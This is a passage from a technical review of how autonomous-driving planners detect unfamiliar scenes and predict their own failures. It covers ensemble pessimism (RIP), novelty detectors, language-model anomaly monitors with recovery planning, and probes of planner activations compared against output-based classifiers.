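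*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner that scores 8,192 fixed trajectories. Its uncertainty measure sorts a sample of these into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each. It then divides each sum by the total to get five shares, p₁ to p₅, and computes their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The entropy is 0.22 if one direction has 96% of the total and the others have 1% each, and 1.61 if all five are equal. A high value can mean that the situation is beyond the planner's ability, but it can also mean that several directions are good.

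When Sima and colleagues replaced uncertain plans with preset safe ones, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4% to 99.7%, but the score for making progress fell from 86.5% to 8.2%. Either the method flagged far too many plans as uncertain or the preset plans were far too cautious. They had more success when they reduced the planner's entropy by making small updates to its weights during the test, which raised the overall driving score from 90.3% to 92.6%. However, their method favoured sample trajectories that did well on the test set, so part of that gain may not carry over to new roads.

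## Can a planner detect unfamiliar conditions and recover?

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes a robot that drove more cautiously in unfamiliar places. In familiar places, a neural network guided it using camera images, and it moved 50% faster than under a safe baseline policy. An autoencoder, the kind of network SelfOracle uses, checked whether new input resembled the training data. If the input was too different, the robot went back to the baseline, so it could safely collect data in the new place and train on it.

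In his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), Richter shows that such a robot can even start with no training. Every place is unfamiliar to it at first, and more places become familiar as it gains experience.

This scheme needs a baseline that is safe everywhere. A robot with no traffic around it can be cautious and lose little but time, but a car that slows sharply on a highway creates a new danger. A cautious car can also end up barely moving, as happened when Sima and colleagues replaced uncertain plans with preset safe ones.

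### Planning for the most pessimistic model

Richter and Roy used an autoencoder because they doubted that ensembles or dropout could reliably measure uncertainty on inputs very different from the training data. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) instead built an ensemble into the planner. Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), keeps using the learned planner in unfamiliar scenes but makes it more cautious.

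Each model in the ensemble learns from recordings of expert driving. Given a scene x and a possible trajectory y, model k estimates qₖ(y | x), the likelihood that an expert would drive that trajectory. The planner then chooses

y* = arg max over y of [ minₖ log qₖ(y | x) + log p(G | y) ].

The second term is higher the closer the trajectory ends to the goal G. The first is the lowest score that any model gives the trajectory, so the planner picks the trajectory that does best in the eyes of its harshest critic. Disagreement between the models is the sign of novelty:

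u(y) = Varₖ [ log qₖ(y | x) ].

Suppose a car reaches its first roundabout. Trajectory A cuts across the central island, and trajectory B goes around it. Both end equally close to the goal, so the choice between them depends only on the models' scores.

| Trajectory | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, across the island | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
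| B, around the island | −4 | −5 | −6 | −5 | −6 | 0.67 |

With model 1 alone, the car would drive across the island. RIP compares the lowest scores, −10 and −6, and chooses B.

Filos and colleagues also tested a version that uses the average score. In this example it would choose A, but if model 3 scored A at −14, A's average would fall to −5.3 and this version would choose B too. Because the scores are log-likelihoods, one very low likelihood lowers the average a lot, so this version is also fairly cautious.

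The method works if the models make different mistakes in unfamiliar scenes. A dangerous trajectory may then score well with one or two models by accident, but rarely with all of them.

In practice, the planner starts with a trajectory and adjusts it in small steps to raise the score, rather than choosing from a short list. A version that chose from a fixed library of trajectories did noticeably worse in unfamiliar scenes.

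### Asking an expert

Caution is not always enough, so Filos and colleagues added an adaptive version, AdaRIP, which works as follows:

1. Compute RIP's preferred trajectory.
2. Compute the variance of the models' scores for that trajectory.
3. If the variance exceeds a threshold, ask an expert for a trajectory and follow it.
4. Add the expert's trajectory to the training data and update the models.

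The second step measures only the chosen trajectory's variance. With a threshold of 5 in the roundabout example, the pessimistic version would choose B, whose variance is 0.67, and drive on without asking for help. The averaging version would choose A, whose variance is 18, and ask for help. A planner can therefore drive through a very unfamiliar scene without asking for help if it chooses a trajectory that all its models score well.

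The expert in the experiments was CARLA's autopilot, which, unlike a human driver, can answer at once. The success rate on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. Filos and colleagues warn that this kind of learning needs many examples and can make the models forget what they learned earlier, and they did not solve either problem.

### What RIP achieved in 2020

To test recovery, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of tasks in the CARLA driving simulator. The planners learned from drives in one town and were then tested on hills, roundabouts and turns that were not right-angled, which that town does not have. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination without a collision or a traffic violation.

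| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, highest score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score (RIP) | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, lowest score (RIP) | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The second row serves as a control because its method uses an ensemble, as RIP does, but relies on the most optimistic model. It succeeded in 6% of roundabout drives, compared with 42% for the pessimistic version, so the gain came from caution and not merely from having more networks. The results for unusual turns are less clear, because their standard errors are between 9 and 14 percentage points.

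Even the best version failed on more than half of the roundabout drives. The single-model planner and another called Learning by Cheating had succeeded in nearly 100% of standard test drives in a second, similar town, but succeeded in only 20% and 8% of roundabout drives, respectively.

Filos and colleagues also collected 50 crashes for each method and examined the uncertainty four seconds before impact. They found that RIP's variance was useful for detecting an upcoming crash, but the single model's score for its own plan was not. This fits the wider finding that networks can be confident when they are wrong.

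On the real drives in nuScenes, the pessimistic version's path in Boston was 3.29 metres from the recorded path on average, compared with 3.64 metres for the single model. In Singapore, its end points were off by 8.09 metres, compared with 8.91. These gains are weak evidence of recovery, because the test was open-loop and the researchers could not ensure that its scenes differed in kind from the training data.

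All these figures date from 2020, and the planners tested on CARNOVEL were trained in only one simulated town. The training data for a current policy trained on many towns would probably include roundabouts, but it would still lack other conditions.

Later planners apply similar pessimism to other sources of error. In *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025), the perception network estimates how uncertain its own output is. The planner then limits the average loss in the worst outcomes for every probability distribution close to the estimated one. In the paper's experiments, this was the only method that planned safe motion in out-of-distribution scenes without extra training.

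*When Environments Shift* (2026) combines generative models with robust conformal prediction. Ordinary conformal prediction uses past errors to set a safety margin. For example, if 95% of pedestrians ended up within 0.8 metres of their predicted positions, the planner keeps an extra 0.8 metres away. The 95% rate is guaranteed only while new conditions resemble the old ones. Robust versions widen the margin to cover a limited amount of change, so someone must decide in advance how much change to allow for.

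### Why novelty and failure differ

A novelty detector and a failure predictor would flag the same scenes if policies failed in every unfamiliar scene and in no others. The table shows the four combinations of scene familiarity and policy failure.

| | The policy drives well | The policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scene** | The car goes straight through a quiet intersection. | The car turns left through dense traffic and hits another vehicle. |
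| **Unfamiliar scene** | The car passes a boat on a trailer and keeps a safe distance. | The car crosses a passenger drop-off area and leaves the drivable surface. |

Even a perfect novelty detector would raise a false alarm for the boat and miss the left turn. Novelty scores have also been weak predictors of failure for the end-to-end planner VAD.

"Unfamiliar" itself has several meanings. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review of the field, separate the conditions a system must handle, called its operational design domain, from the conditions its model has learned. They illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for European cars:

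- A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain.
- A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it from the few training images that show it.
- The model may fail to learn another sign because of the settings that engineers chose for its training.

A detector that compares images with the training data could flag the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare European one. It would probably miss the last sign, since nothing about the image is new.

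The right response to an alert also depends on its cause. A car outside its domain should stop driving itself, while one that meets a rare sign inside the domain may only need to slow down and save the images for training. Hodge and colleagues list further causes of changed input, including blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings and heavier fog than the designers expected. A blurred camera needs repair rather than more training data. The researchers recommend that developers decide before deployment what the system should do immediately after an alert and how engineers will then correct the problem.

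### Checking the scene and the plan together

Both failures in the four-cell table come from *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). REDOUBT is designed to catch failures in familiar as well as unfamiliar scenes, with one module for the scene and another for the plan.

The scene module works on the planner's internal encoding of the road and traffic. It uses flow matching, a generative AI technique, to learn how to transform random noise into encodings of familiar scenes in many small steps. The module then runs this transformation backwards on a new encoding to calculate its likelihood, and marks the scene as unfamiliar if the likelihood is low.

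The plan module estimates the risk that the trajectory will cause a collision or leave the drivable area. Recorded collisions are scarce, so its training labels come from geometry. The method covers the car's outline with circles of radius R and measures the distance d from each circle to the nearest obstacle or road edge. If d is less than R, the trajectory gets a penalty of exp(R − d) − 1 for an obstacle and R − d for a road edge. With a radius of 1.2 metres, an obstacle at 1 metre adds 0.22 and one at 0.2 metres adds 1.72, while a road edge at the same distances adds 0.2 and 1. Trajectories whose average penalty exceeds a threshold count as unsafe.

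The researchers tested four planners on nuPlan, a collection of real drives that also supports closed-loop simulation. nuPlan sorts scenes into 73 types. The researchers treated the more common half of the types, which make up 95% of the data, as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar.

In simulations where traffic reacted to the car, REDOUBT's average ROC-AUC was 0.82 for detecting unfamiliar scenes, 0.76 for predicting at-fault collisions and 0.79 for predicting departures from the drivable area. These are clear improvements on the methods it was compared with, but at the threshold that catches 95% of collisions, REDOUBT still flags 58% of the scenes without one. At the threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar scenes, it misses 61% of the unfamiliar ones.

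The paper also gives a much better-looking figure, a recall of 90.5% for the two modules together. For this figure, it counts every unfamiliar scene as "potentially unsafe", even if the car drove through it without any violation. Failures in familiar scenes contribute only 1.2 percentage points to this recall. Flagging every unfamiliar scene would therefore give a recall of at least 89%, even without predicting any failures in familiar scenes.

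Wang, Zhou and colleagues also compared REDOUBT with RIP's variance in open loop. For all four planners, REDOUBT more accurately ranked plans by how far they would stray from the recorded drive. This comparison tested imitation error, so it doesn't show which method would better warn of a crash.

### When each object is familiar but the combination is not

Some scenes are strange because of what they mean rather than how they look. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls these semantic anomalies. For example, Tesla's Autopilot has disengaged behind a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off, and Tesla cars have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The perception software was arguably right to detect traffic lights and stop signs, and the error was in treating them as instructions to the car.

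Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor that checks the camera image twice a second. An object detector turns the image into a list of phrases, such as a traffic light "on a truck". A program inserts the list into a prompt for a large language model, which reasons through the objects and decides whether any could cause the car to make a mistake.

Tests of the detector in CARLA used stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and out-of-place objects such as an elephant or an aeroplane in the next lane. Two older detectors served as baselines. SCOD estimates the uncertainty of the perception network, and the other measures how far an image's features lie from those of normal scenes.

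| Monitor | Anomalies caught | FPR, single observations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model, correct object list | 100% | 8% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |
| Feature distance | 48% | 21% |

The scoring rule favours recall because it counts a single alarm at any point while the anomaly is in view as a success. The older detectors were scored the same way and still missed at least half of the anomalies, so the rule alone can't explain the language model's 92%.

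The monitor often raised false alarms, flagging 46% of observations at ordinary traffic lights. Most of the errors came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the researchers supplied a correct list of objects, the false alarm rate at traffic lights fell to 15%.

The monitor was also no use for detecting perception errors. In normal scenes, it raised an alarm for only 9% of the images that the car's object detector got wrong, and for 42% of those it got right. SCOD detected 80% of the errors, with a false positive rate of 46%. A car would need both kinds of monitor, and both would raise false alarms.

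In a second experiment, with a robot arm, the language model flagged 86% of the objects that people considered confusing, such as a purple spatula near purple blocks, and only 16% of the harmless ones. But the arm's learned policy failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object on the table, often for no clear reason. The deeper limit is that the language model could identify what might confuse a person but had no information about this policy's particular weaknesses. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which applies a similar method with newer models, also stresses that the monitor needs information about the strengths and limits of the vehicle it supervises.

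### Choosing a recovery before the slow model answers

A large language model may need several seconds to reason about a scene. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that keeps multiple courses of action available to a robot while the model reasons.

AESOP first runs a fast check. A small language model converts the description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. AESOP then finds the closest match among stored embeddings from normal operation, or the closest five in most of the experiments. If the scene is less similar to past experience than 95% of normal scenes are, AESOP flags it as an anomaly. The check runs 20 times a second on a computer small enough for a drone.

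When the fast check detects an anomaly, it queries a larger model, which either lets the current plan continue or chooses a recovery. This second stage handles cases like the boat on the trailer, which is unfamiliar but harmless. In a test with a real drone, the fast check flagged an unexpected keyboard on the ground, and the larger model correctly let the landing continue.

While the larger model is working, the robot follows a path from which every recovery is still possible. The planner computes one trajectory for each recovery and requires all of them to share the same control inputs for the next K time steps:

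uⁱ(s) = uʲ(s) for all recoveries i and j, and for s = t, …, t + K.

K is the longest time the larger model may take. After that, the trajectories can separate.

For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second might detect an unusual object 50 metres ahead. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 22.5 metres to stop. If it holds its speed for two seconds while the language model assesses the object, it will be only 20 metres away and unable to stop in time. If it slows gently during those two seconds, at 2 metres per second squared, it will be 24 metres away and moving at 11 metres per second, so it can still stop in about 12 metres. If the model classifies the object as harmless, the car will have lost little time.

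Sinha and colleagues proved that the robot will reach the chosen recovery area if a safe plan exists at the start, the robot moves as its mathematical model predicts, and the answer arrives within K. In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP reached the area every time. An earlier planner that kept recoveries available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that planned a recovery only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

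The simulations allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. On the real drone's computer, cloud queries with step-by-step reasoning took 3.1 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. A car at 50 km/h covers 43 metres in 3.1 seconds and about 260 metres in 18.9. Newer models may be faster, but a mobile network can't guarantee an answer within a fixed time. Sinha and colleagues left open what the robot should do if the answer comes too late.

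Reaching the chosen area also doesn't help if the choice was wrong. In a test on written descriptions of air taxi flights, GPT-4 failed to call for a recovery in 11% of the dangerous anomalies and called for one in 10% of the harmless ones.

On Elhafsi and colleagues' driving scenes, the fast check caught 95% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 5% using embeddings from Mistral, a model with seven billion parameters, although it was given correct lists of objects. A version that worked directly on camera images caught 86% at the same false positive rate. But when its stored examples came only from routes without anomalies, its false positive rate rose to 57%, because it flagged ordinary scenery on new routes, as a detector of unfamiliar images would.

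*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that avoids the wait by doing the slow reasoning in advance. During normal operation, it regularly uses a vision-language model to find places that match a description such as "vacant road shoulders", and stores their coordinates. A reasoning model also lists general dangers, such as being near a human or in high temperatures.

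When an alarm sounds, FORTRESS only needs to plan a path to one of the stored places. It describes what is near each point on the path and compares the embedding of that description with the embeddings of the listed dangers. A point counts as unsafe if its description is closer to a danger than nearly all descriptions from past safe operation are. This lets the system plan a path near a ladder but avoid a person standing on one, even if it has no record of an accident with a ladder.

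On invented descriptions of driving scenes, the best embedding model recognised 83% of unsafe descriptions and 98% of safe ones. The reasoning model o4-mini, when asked at the moment of danger, recognised 88% of the unsafe descriptions and 85% of the safe ones. The result depended heavily on the embedding model. The one that did best on driving averaged 90% across safe and unsafe driving descriptions, but only 66% on data from a walking robot in a room under construction. Developers would have to test embedding models for each kind of vehicle and setting.

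FORTRESS also relies on a separate monitor to signal a problem. If a car misjudges an ordinary left turn and no monitor detects the error, the car won't use the stored places on the shoulder.

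## Can a policy's internal state predict its failures, or is a separate predictor better?

A probe, which is a small model trained on a driving policy's internal activations, can predict many of the policy's failures, but it is less clear that a predictor needs those activations. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this on the end-to-end planner VAD. A classifier given only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path did better than a probe, and adding VAD's internal state to the classifier did not clearly improve it. The strongest results for probes come from closed-loop simulation studies, which examined different failures and compared probes with simpler baselines.

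### Three designs

A policy can estimate its own risk of failure. For example, openpilot's driving model estimates the probability of its own disengagement. This takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already analysed the scene. But if engineers train the network to drive and estimate risk at the same time, the two tasks can interfere with each other. Its training data would also contain few failures to learn from.

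A probe avoids the interference because engineers freeze the policy, then record its activations and train a small model on them. They need access to the policy's code, and they will probably have to retrain the probe whenever the policy changes.

An independent predictor uses only the policy's inputs, its outputs or both, so an outside company could build one without the policy's code. If the predictor analyses the camera images with its own network, it needs more computing power, but it may detect things the policy missed.

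In one of Xiong and colleagues' simulated drives, UniAD did not detect a bus in front of the car. A probe that relied on UniAD's internal state predicted no collision, and the car crashed. A predictor with its own object detector might have caught the error. A predictor that used UniAD's list of detected objects would have overlooked the bus, as the probe did, even though it did not use UniAD's activations.

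### Two early predictors

Zhang and Cho trained a "safety policy" to predict when a driving network would depart from an expert in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016), two years before Hecker and colleagues' paper. The safety policy takes the output of the driving network's last image-processing layer as its input, so it is a probe of that network's internal state.

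The expert was a rule-based program that knew the exact positions of all the cars in TORCS, a racing simulator. A frame counted as unsafe if the driving policy's steering differed from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. About 22% of the initial training frames met this criterion. Whenever the safety policy classified a frame as unsafe, the expert took over.

With this arrangement, a network trained only on the expert's recorded driving drove perfectly on three test tracks, with the expert driving 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with traffic. Zhang and Cho do not report a comparison in which the expert took over at random times for the same share of the driving. They judged from sample frames that the safety policy responded mainly to other cars and the start of sharp bends.

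Zhang and Cho also used the safety policy in a training method called SafeDAgger. They added the frames the safety policy flagged, along with the expert's steering, to the training data and retrained both networks. After three rounds, the driving network drove perfectly without the expert.

In the main experiment, the safety policy gave no advance warning because it evaluated only the current frame. In one extra run, the safety policy predicted departures a second ahead. Zhang and Cho report a similar trend but give no figures.

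Hecker and colleagues' predictor is closer to an independent model. It receives the same inputs as the driving network (four recent camera images, plus recent speeds and steering angles) but not the driving network's output. The paper describes the two as sharing all but their last layers, but they were probably separate in the tests, because the researchers trained them on separate data and trained three failure predictors for one driving network.

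To measure the benefit, Hecker and colleagues ranked the test scenes by predicted risk and assigned the riskiest to a person. They compared this with handing over control at regular intervals. When a person drove 25% of the time, the "safety gain" over regular handovers was 19.0% for the strictest definition of failure, 64.7% for the middle one and 153.7% for the loosest.

The paper doesn't define this gain. It can't be the ratio of the two reductions in failures, because with 40% manual driving the largest gain is 349.9%, which would mean removing more failures than there were. The figures do make sense as a ratio of the failures that remain. On that reading, and if regular handovers remove failures in proportion to driving time, failures fell by the following amounts:

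| Share driven by a person | Regular handovers | 2 km/h or 5 degrees | 3 km/h or 7 degrees | 5 km/h or 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% | 27% | 41% |
| 25% | 25% | 37% | 54% | 70% |
| 40% | 40% | 56% | 72% | 87% |

The predictor also did better than an uncertainty score based on dropout. Its advantage was smallest for the strictest definition, perhaps because small differences in speed and steering are mostly noise.

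No person took over in this test. The researchers defined failure as disagreeing with a human driver, which makes human driving correct by definition, so they removed the selected scenes from the count of failures. The table therefore shows how well the predictor ranked scenes, and a real driver would prevent fewer failures than the table reports.

### RiskMonitor

Current end-to-end planners have a more organised internal state than those early networks. UniAD and VAD represent each road user as a token, a list of a few hundred numbers that later parts of the network turn into a forecast of that road user's movement. Another token represents the car's own plan. RiskMonitor, Xiong and colleagues' probe, estimates the risk of collision from these tokens:

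1. Run the frozen planner on recorded drives, and save its plans and tokens.
2. Label a plan 1 if it comes within a metre of where any road user really was during the next three seconds, and 0 otherwise. About 8% of plans are positive.
3. Train a small network to compare the plan's token with the road users' tokens. It learns which road users to give the most weight and outputs a probability of collision.

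This version is called RiskMonitor-T. RiskMonitor-G also receives the planner's forecasts, given as the distance and direction from the car to each road user at six moments along the plan. It scores each road user separately and adds the highest score to the result, since a collision with any one of them is enough for the plan to fail.

Xiong and colleagues compared both with the overlap test from their ensemble experiments, a simple rule that needs no training. The table gives ROC-AUC, then PR-AUC, on nuScenes recordings. Random guessing would give a PR-AUC of about 0.08.

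| Planner | Overlap rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.82 / 0.36 | 0.90 / 0.62 |
| VAD | 0.72 / 0.38 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.51 |
| GenAD | 0.77 / 0.44 | 0.87 / 0.46 | 0.90 / 0.56 |
| SparseDrive | 0.78 / 0.48 | 0.88 / 0.46 | 0.91 / 0.55 |

The tokens alone had no higher PR-AUC than the rule on any planner. The rule is precise when it finds an overlap, but it finds overlaps in only 45% to 61% of collisions and gives all plans without a detected overlap a score of zero. RiskMonitor-T is less precise at the top of its ranking but can rank those plans.

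Most of RiskMonitor-G's improvement comes from the forecasts. On UniAD, adding them raised PR-AUC by 17 points, and the separate score for each road user added another 9. But the forecasts are outputs of the planner, so an independent predictor could use them too. Xiong and colleagues did not train a version that used the forecasts but not the tokens, so their results don't show how much the tokens add.

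Depending on the planner, 10.6% to 20.7% of collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. With thresholds that flagged 10% of safe frames, RiskMonitor-G caught 79% of UniAD's collisions with detected objects but only 17.5% of those with undetected ones, though there were only about 40 of these. UniAD passes on only the objects it is tracking, so later stages receive little information about the rest. On VAD, RiskMonitor-G caught 75% of the collisions with undetected objects, a slightly higher share than for detected ones. VAD's tokens apparently contain some information about objects that it doesn't report, so a probe does not always miss what the policy misses.

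In NeuroNCAP's dangerous simulated scenes, the researchers made the car brake whenever a monitor raised an alarm. UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 33.3% with the overlap rule, 26.5% with RiskMonitor-T and 23.7% with RiskMonitor-G. The tokens seemed most useful against oncoming vehicles, where RiskMonitor-T cut the collision rate from 85.2% to 43.6%, while the rule cut it only to 81.6%. However, the monitors used different thresholds, and RiskMonitor-T's generally allowed more false alarms, which may explain part of its lead.

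### How SRP computes a risk score

RiskMonitor predicts whether the current plan will bring the car too close to someone. SRP, an October 2026 probe by Liang and colleagues, predicts collisions, violations and route deviations that actually occur in simulation.

SRP uses three kinds of tokens. Actor tokens represent other road users, ego tokens represent the car's own motion or plan, and map tokens represent lanes and other parts of the road. At each step, it computes a score as follows:

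1. Rescale the numbers in each token, using averages from the training routes.
2. Multiply each number by a learned weight and add up the results, plus a constant. This gives the token a risk value ℓ. There is one set of weights, called a risk direction, for each kind of token.
3. Combine the risk values of all N tokens by log-mean-exp pooling: g = log[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓₙ)].
4. Convert g to a score between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + exp(−g)).

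Suppose a scene has four tokens, with risk values of −2 for a parked car, 3 for a cyclist, −1 for the automated vehicle's own plan and −2 for the lane. Their average is −0.5, which would give a score of 0.38 and mask the cyclist's high risk. Log-mean-exp gives log[(0.14 + 20.09 + 0.37 + 0.14)/4] = 1.65 and a score of 0.84. Using only the highest value would give a score of 0.95.

Dividing by N keeps the score from rising just because a scene has more tokens. If every token appeared twice, the score would still be 0.84. But adding harmless tokens lowers the score even when the danger is unchanged. With the same cyclist and 96 more tokens at −2, the score falls to 0.25. Because the score is an average, the most numerous kind of token influences it most.

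To get training data, Liang and colleagues had each policy drive the Bench2Drive routes and labelled the two seconds before each failure. They used 132 routes for training, 44 for tuning and 44 for testing.

During training, SRP also predicts three types of failure separately: collisions with vehicles or pedestrians, collisions with fixed objects, and rule violations, which include leaving the route. These predictions use the same risk directions, but the final alarm does not use them. The probe has 800 to 2,300 adjustable numbers, and computing its score adds at most 2.67% to the policy's running time.

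### SRP's results and ablations

The best competing method in the main comparison, temporal consistency, measures how much the policy's recent plans and controls have changed, so it needs only the policy's outputs. Liang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on the same information. The table again gives ROC-AUC, then PR-AUC.

| Policy | Temporal consistency | Trained classifier | SRP |
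|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.715 / 0.127 | 0.791 / 0.231 | 0.833 / 0.261 |
| UniAD | 0.751 / 0.167 | 0.749 / 0.218 | 0.868 / 0.339 |
| VAD | 0.810 / 0.131 | 0.790 / 0.257 | 0.853 / 0.320 |

SRP ranked frames best on all three policies, but temporal consistency detected more of DriveTransformer's failures when thresholds were fixed in advance. Two other methods, which estimate how errors about other road users would affect the plan, had ROC-AUCs between 0.50 and 0.68.

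Training a predictor matters as much as where its information comes from. On DriveTransformer, the trained classifier raised the PR-AUC of temporal consistency from 0.127 to 0.231, closing more than three-quarters of the gap to SRP without using the policy's internal state.

Liang and colleagues then retrained SRP on DriveTransformer with parts removed, a test known as ablation:

| Version of SRP | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
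|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.833 | 0.261 |
| Without actor tokens | 0.813 | 0.250 |
| Without ego tokens | 0.784 | 0.229 |
| Without map tokens | 0.821 | 0.251 |
| Actor tokens only | 0.812 | 0.239 |
| Ego tokens only | 0.795 | 0.245 |
| Map tokens only | 0.784 | 0.196 |
| Without the three failure types in training | 0.793 | 0.224 |

Removing the failure types from SRP's training lowered its PR-AUC more than removing any one kind of token. PR-AUC fell to 0.224, slightly below the 0.231 of the classifier trained on outputs, which also did not use failure types. SRP's lead on DriveTransformer may therefore come from better labels rather than from access to the internal state. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether internal or output-based information is more useful.

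The choice of pooling mattered less. A version that used the plain average had a PR-AUC of 0.251.

Performance dropped most when the ego tokens were removed. These tokens probably encode much of the information that an outside monitor can get by measuring the car's speed and reading its planned path. Small differences in the table may not be reliable. For example, actor tokens alone did better than actor and map tokens together, perhaps by chance or because many harmless map tokens diluted the score.

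### The audit of internal monitors

Advani and colleagues compared their probe with a stronger output-based classifier. The probe receives the 512 numbers from which VAD computes its planned path. The output-based classifier receives 24 numbers: nine for the car's current motion, three for the route command (such as "turn left") and twelve for the planned path. A third classifier receives both sets. All three are small neural networks with the same design and training, tested on the same nuScenes recordings.

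The main definition of failure is a planned path that lies more than two metres, on average, from the path the human drove. This definition favours the output classifier, because the planned path is one of the two paths that determine the label. Advani and colleagues therefore added failures that depend on information the output classifier doesn't have, such as the positions of other road users and the edges of the road.

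| Failure | Internal state | Motion, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path over 2 m from the human's, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Over 1 m to one side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading off by over 10 degrees | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Path within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not given |
| Path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

All figures are ROC-AUC. The output classifier did better than the probe even for the road boundary, although it has no map to show where the boundary is. Adding the internal state never brought a statistically clear improvement.

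A weaker baseline would have led to the opposite conclusion. When failure also included collisions, the probe scored 0.844, while the output classifier scored 0.753 with motion and command, 0.815 with the planned path and command, and 0.900 with all three. SRP was compared with methods that used changes in plans and controls, and nobody has tested it against a classifier that combines motion, command and the planned path.

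Advani and colleagues found the same pattern in LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images. In predicting when its lanes would be more than half a metre off, the probe of the internal state scored 0.780, a predictor using the outputs scored 0.825, and one using both scored 0.811. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the internal state to the outputs was −0.035 to 0.008, which rules out a large gain for this classifier but not a small one.

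VAD's wrong headings are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the route command alone scored 0.795 at predicting them. In sharp turns, where most of these errors occur, every monitor performed close to chance, so the high scores mostly came from distinguishing turns from straight driving.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of 900 straight frames and in half of 100 turning frames. A monitor that only detects turns would have a ROC-AUC of 0.84, even though it can't tell which turns the policy will fail on. Kuhn's predictors may have benefited from a similar effect if they learned to recognise busy intersections.

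The audit covers only two networks, and its VAD tests are open-loop, so no planned path led to a real or simulated crash. Its probes are also small classifiers. VAD computes its path from its internal state and the command, so together these contain all the information in the path. When adding the state lowers a score, it is probably because a small classifier handles 512 extra numbers poorly. A better probe might extract more from the state than these did.

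RiskMonitor gives some reason to think so. On VAD and nuScenes, RiskMonitor-T scored 0.85 at predicting which plans would come within a metre of a road user. The audit's probe of the 32 most confidently detected road users scored 0.697 on a very similar event. The labels and frames differ somewhat, but the gap is wide. The audit's output classifier may have been too weak here too, because it did not receive VAD's forecasts for other road users, which greatly helped RiskMonitor-G.

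### Comparing the studies

| | Xiong and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Advani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Recorded drives, open loop | Simulated drives, closed loop | Recorded drives, open loop |
| Main failure | Plan comes within 1 m of a road user in the next 3 s | Collision, violation or route deviation within 2 s | Plan differs from the human's path over 3 s |
| Best output-only rival | Untrained overlap rule | Classifier trained on changes in plans and controls | Classifier trained on motion, command and planned path |
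| Internal state added to that rival? | No | No | Yes |

SRP's ROC-AUC of 0.853 on VAD and the audit's 0.868 measure different things, though the values are close. A path that differs from the human's can still be safe, and a car can run a red light while following a smooth, ordinary path.

SRP tests more relevant failures, since they happened while the policy was driving, but the audit makes a better comparison because it adds the internal state to a strong baseline and changes nothing else. Both results could hold if internal state helps predict crashes and violations but not disagreement with a human's path. SRP's advantage could also disappear against a stronger baseline.

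### What policies represent before a near-collision

A probe can't extract information that the policy doesn't represent. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined when driving policies represent the vehicles they are about to hit. One policy had learned by imitating recorded drivers and another by reinforcement learning. Both received the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so perception errors could not explain their mistakes.

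The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide. They trained linear probes to predict from the policy's activations which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They then compared the probes' output shortly before collisions with its average over whole drives.

In the imitation policy, the signal for vehicles close to the car was weak and spread out two to four seconds before a collision and became strong only in the last second. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it had too few collisions for a firm conclusion. A probe that depends on this signal would warn too late for most purposes, though it could still use other signs of danger, such as speed or heavy traffic. The squares are also too coarse to show small changes in a forecast.

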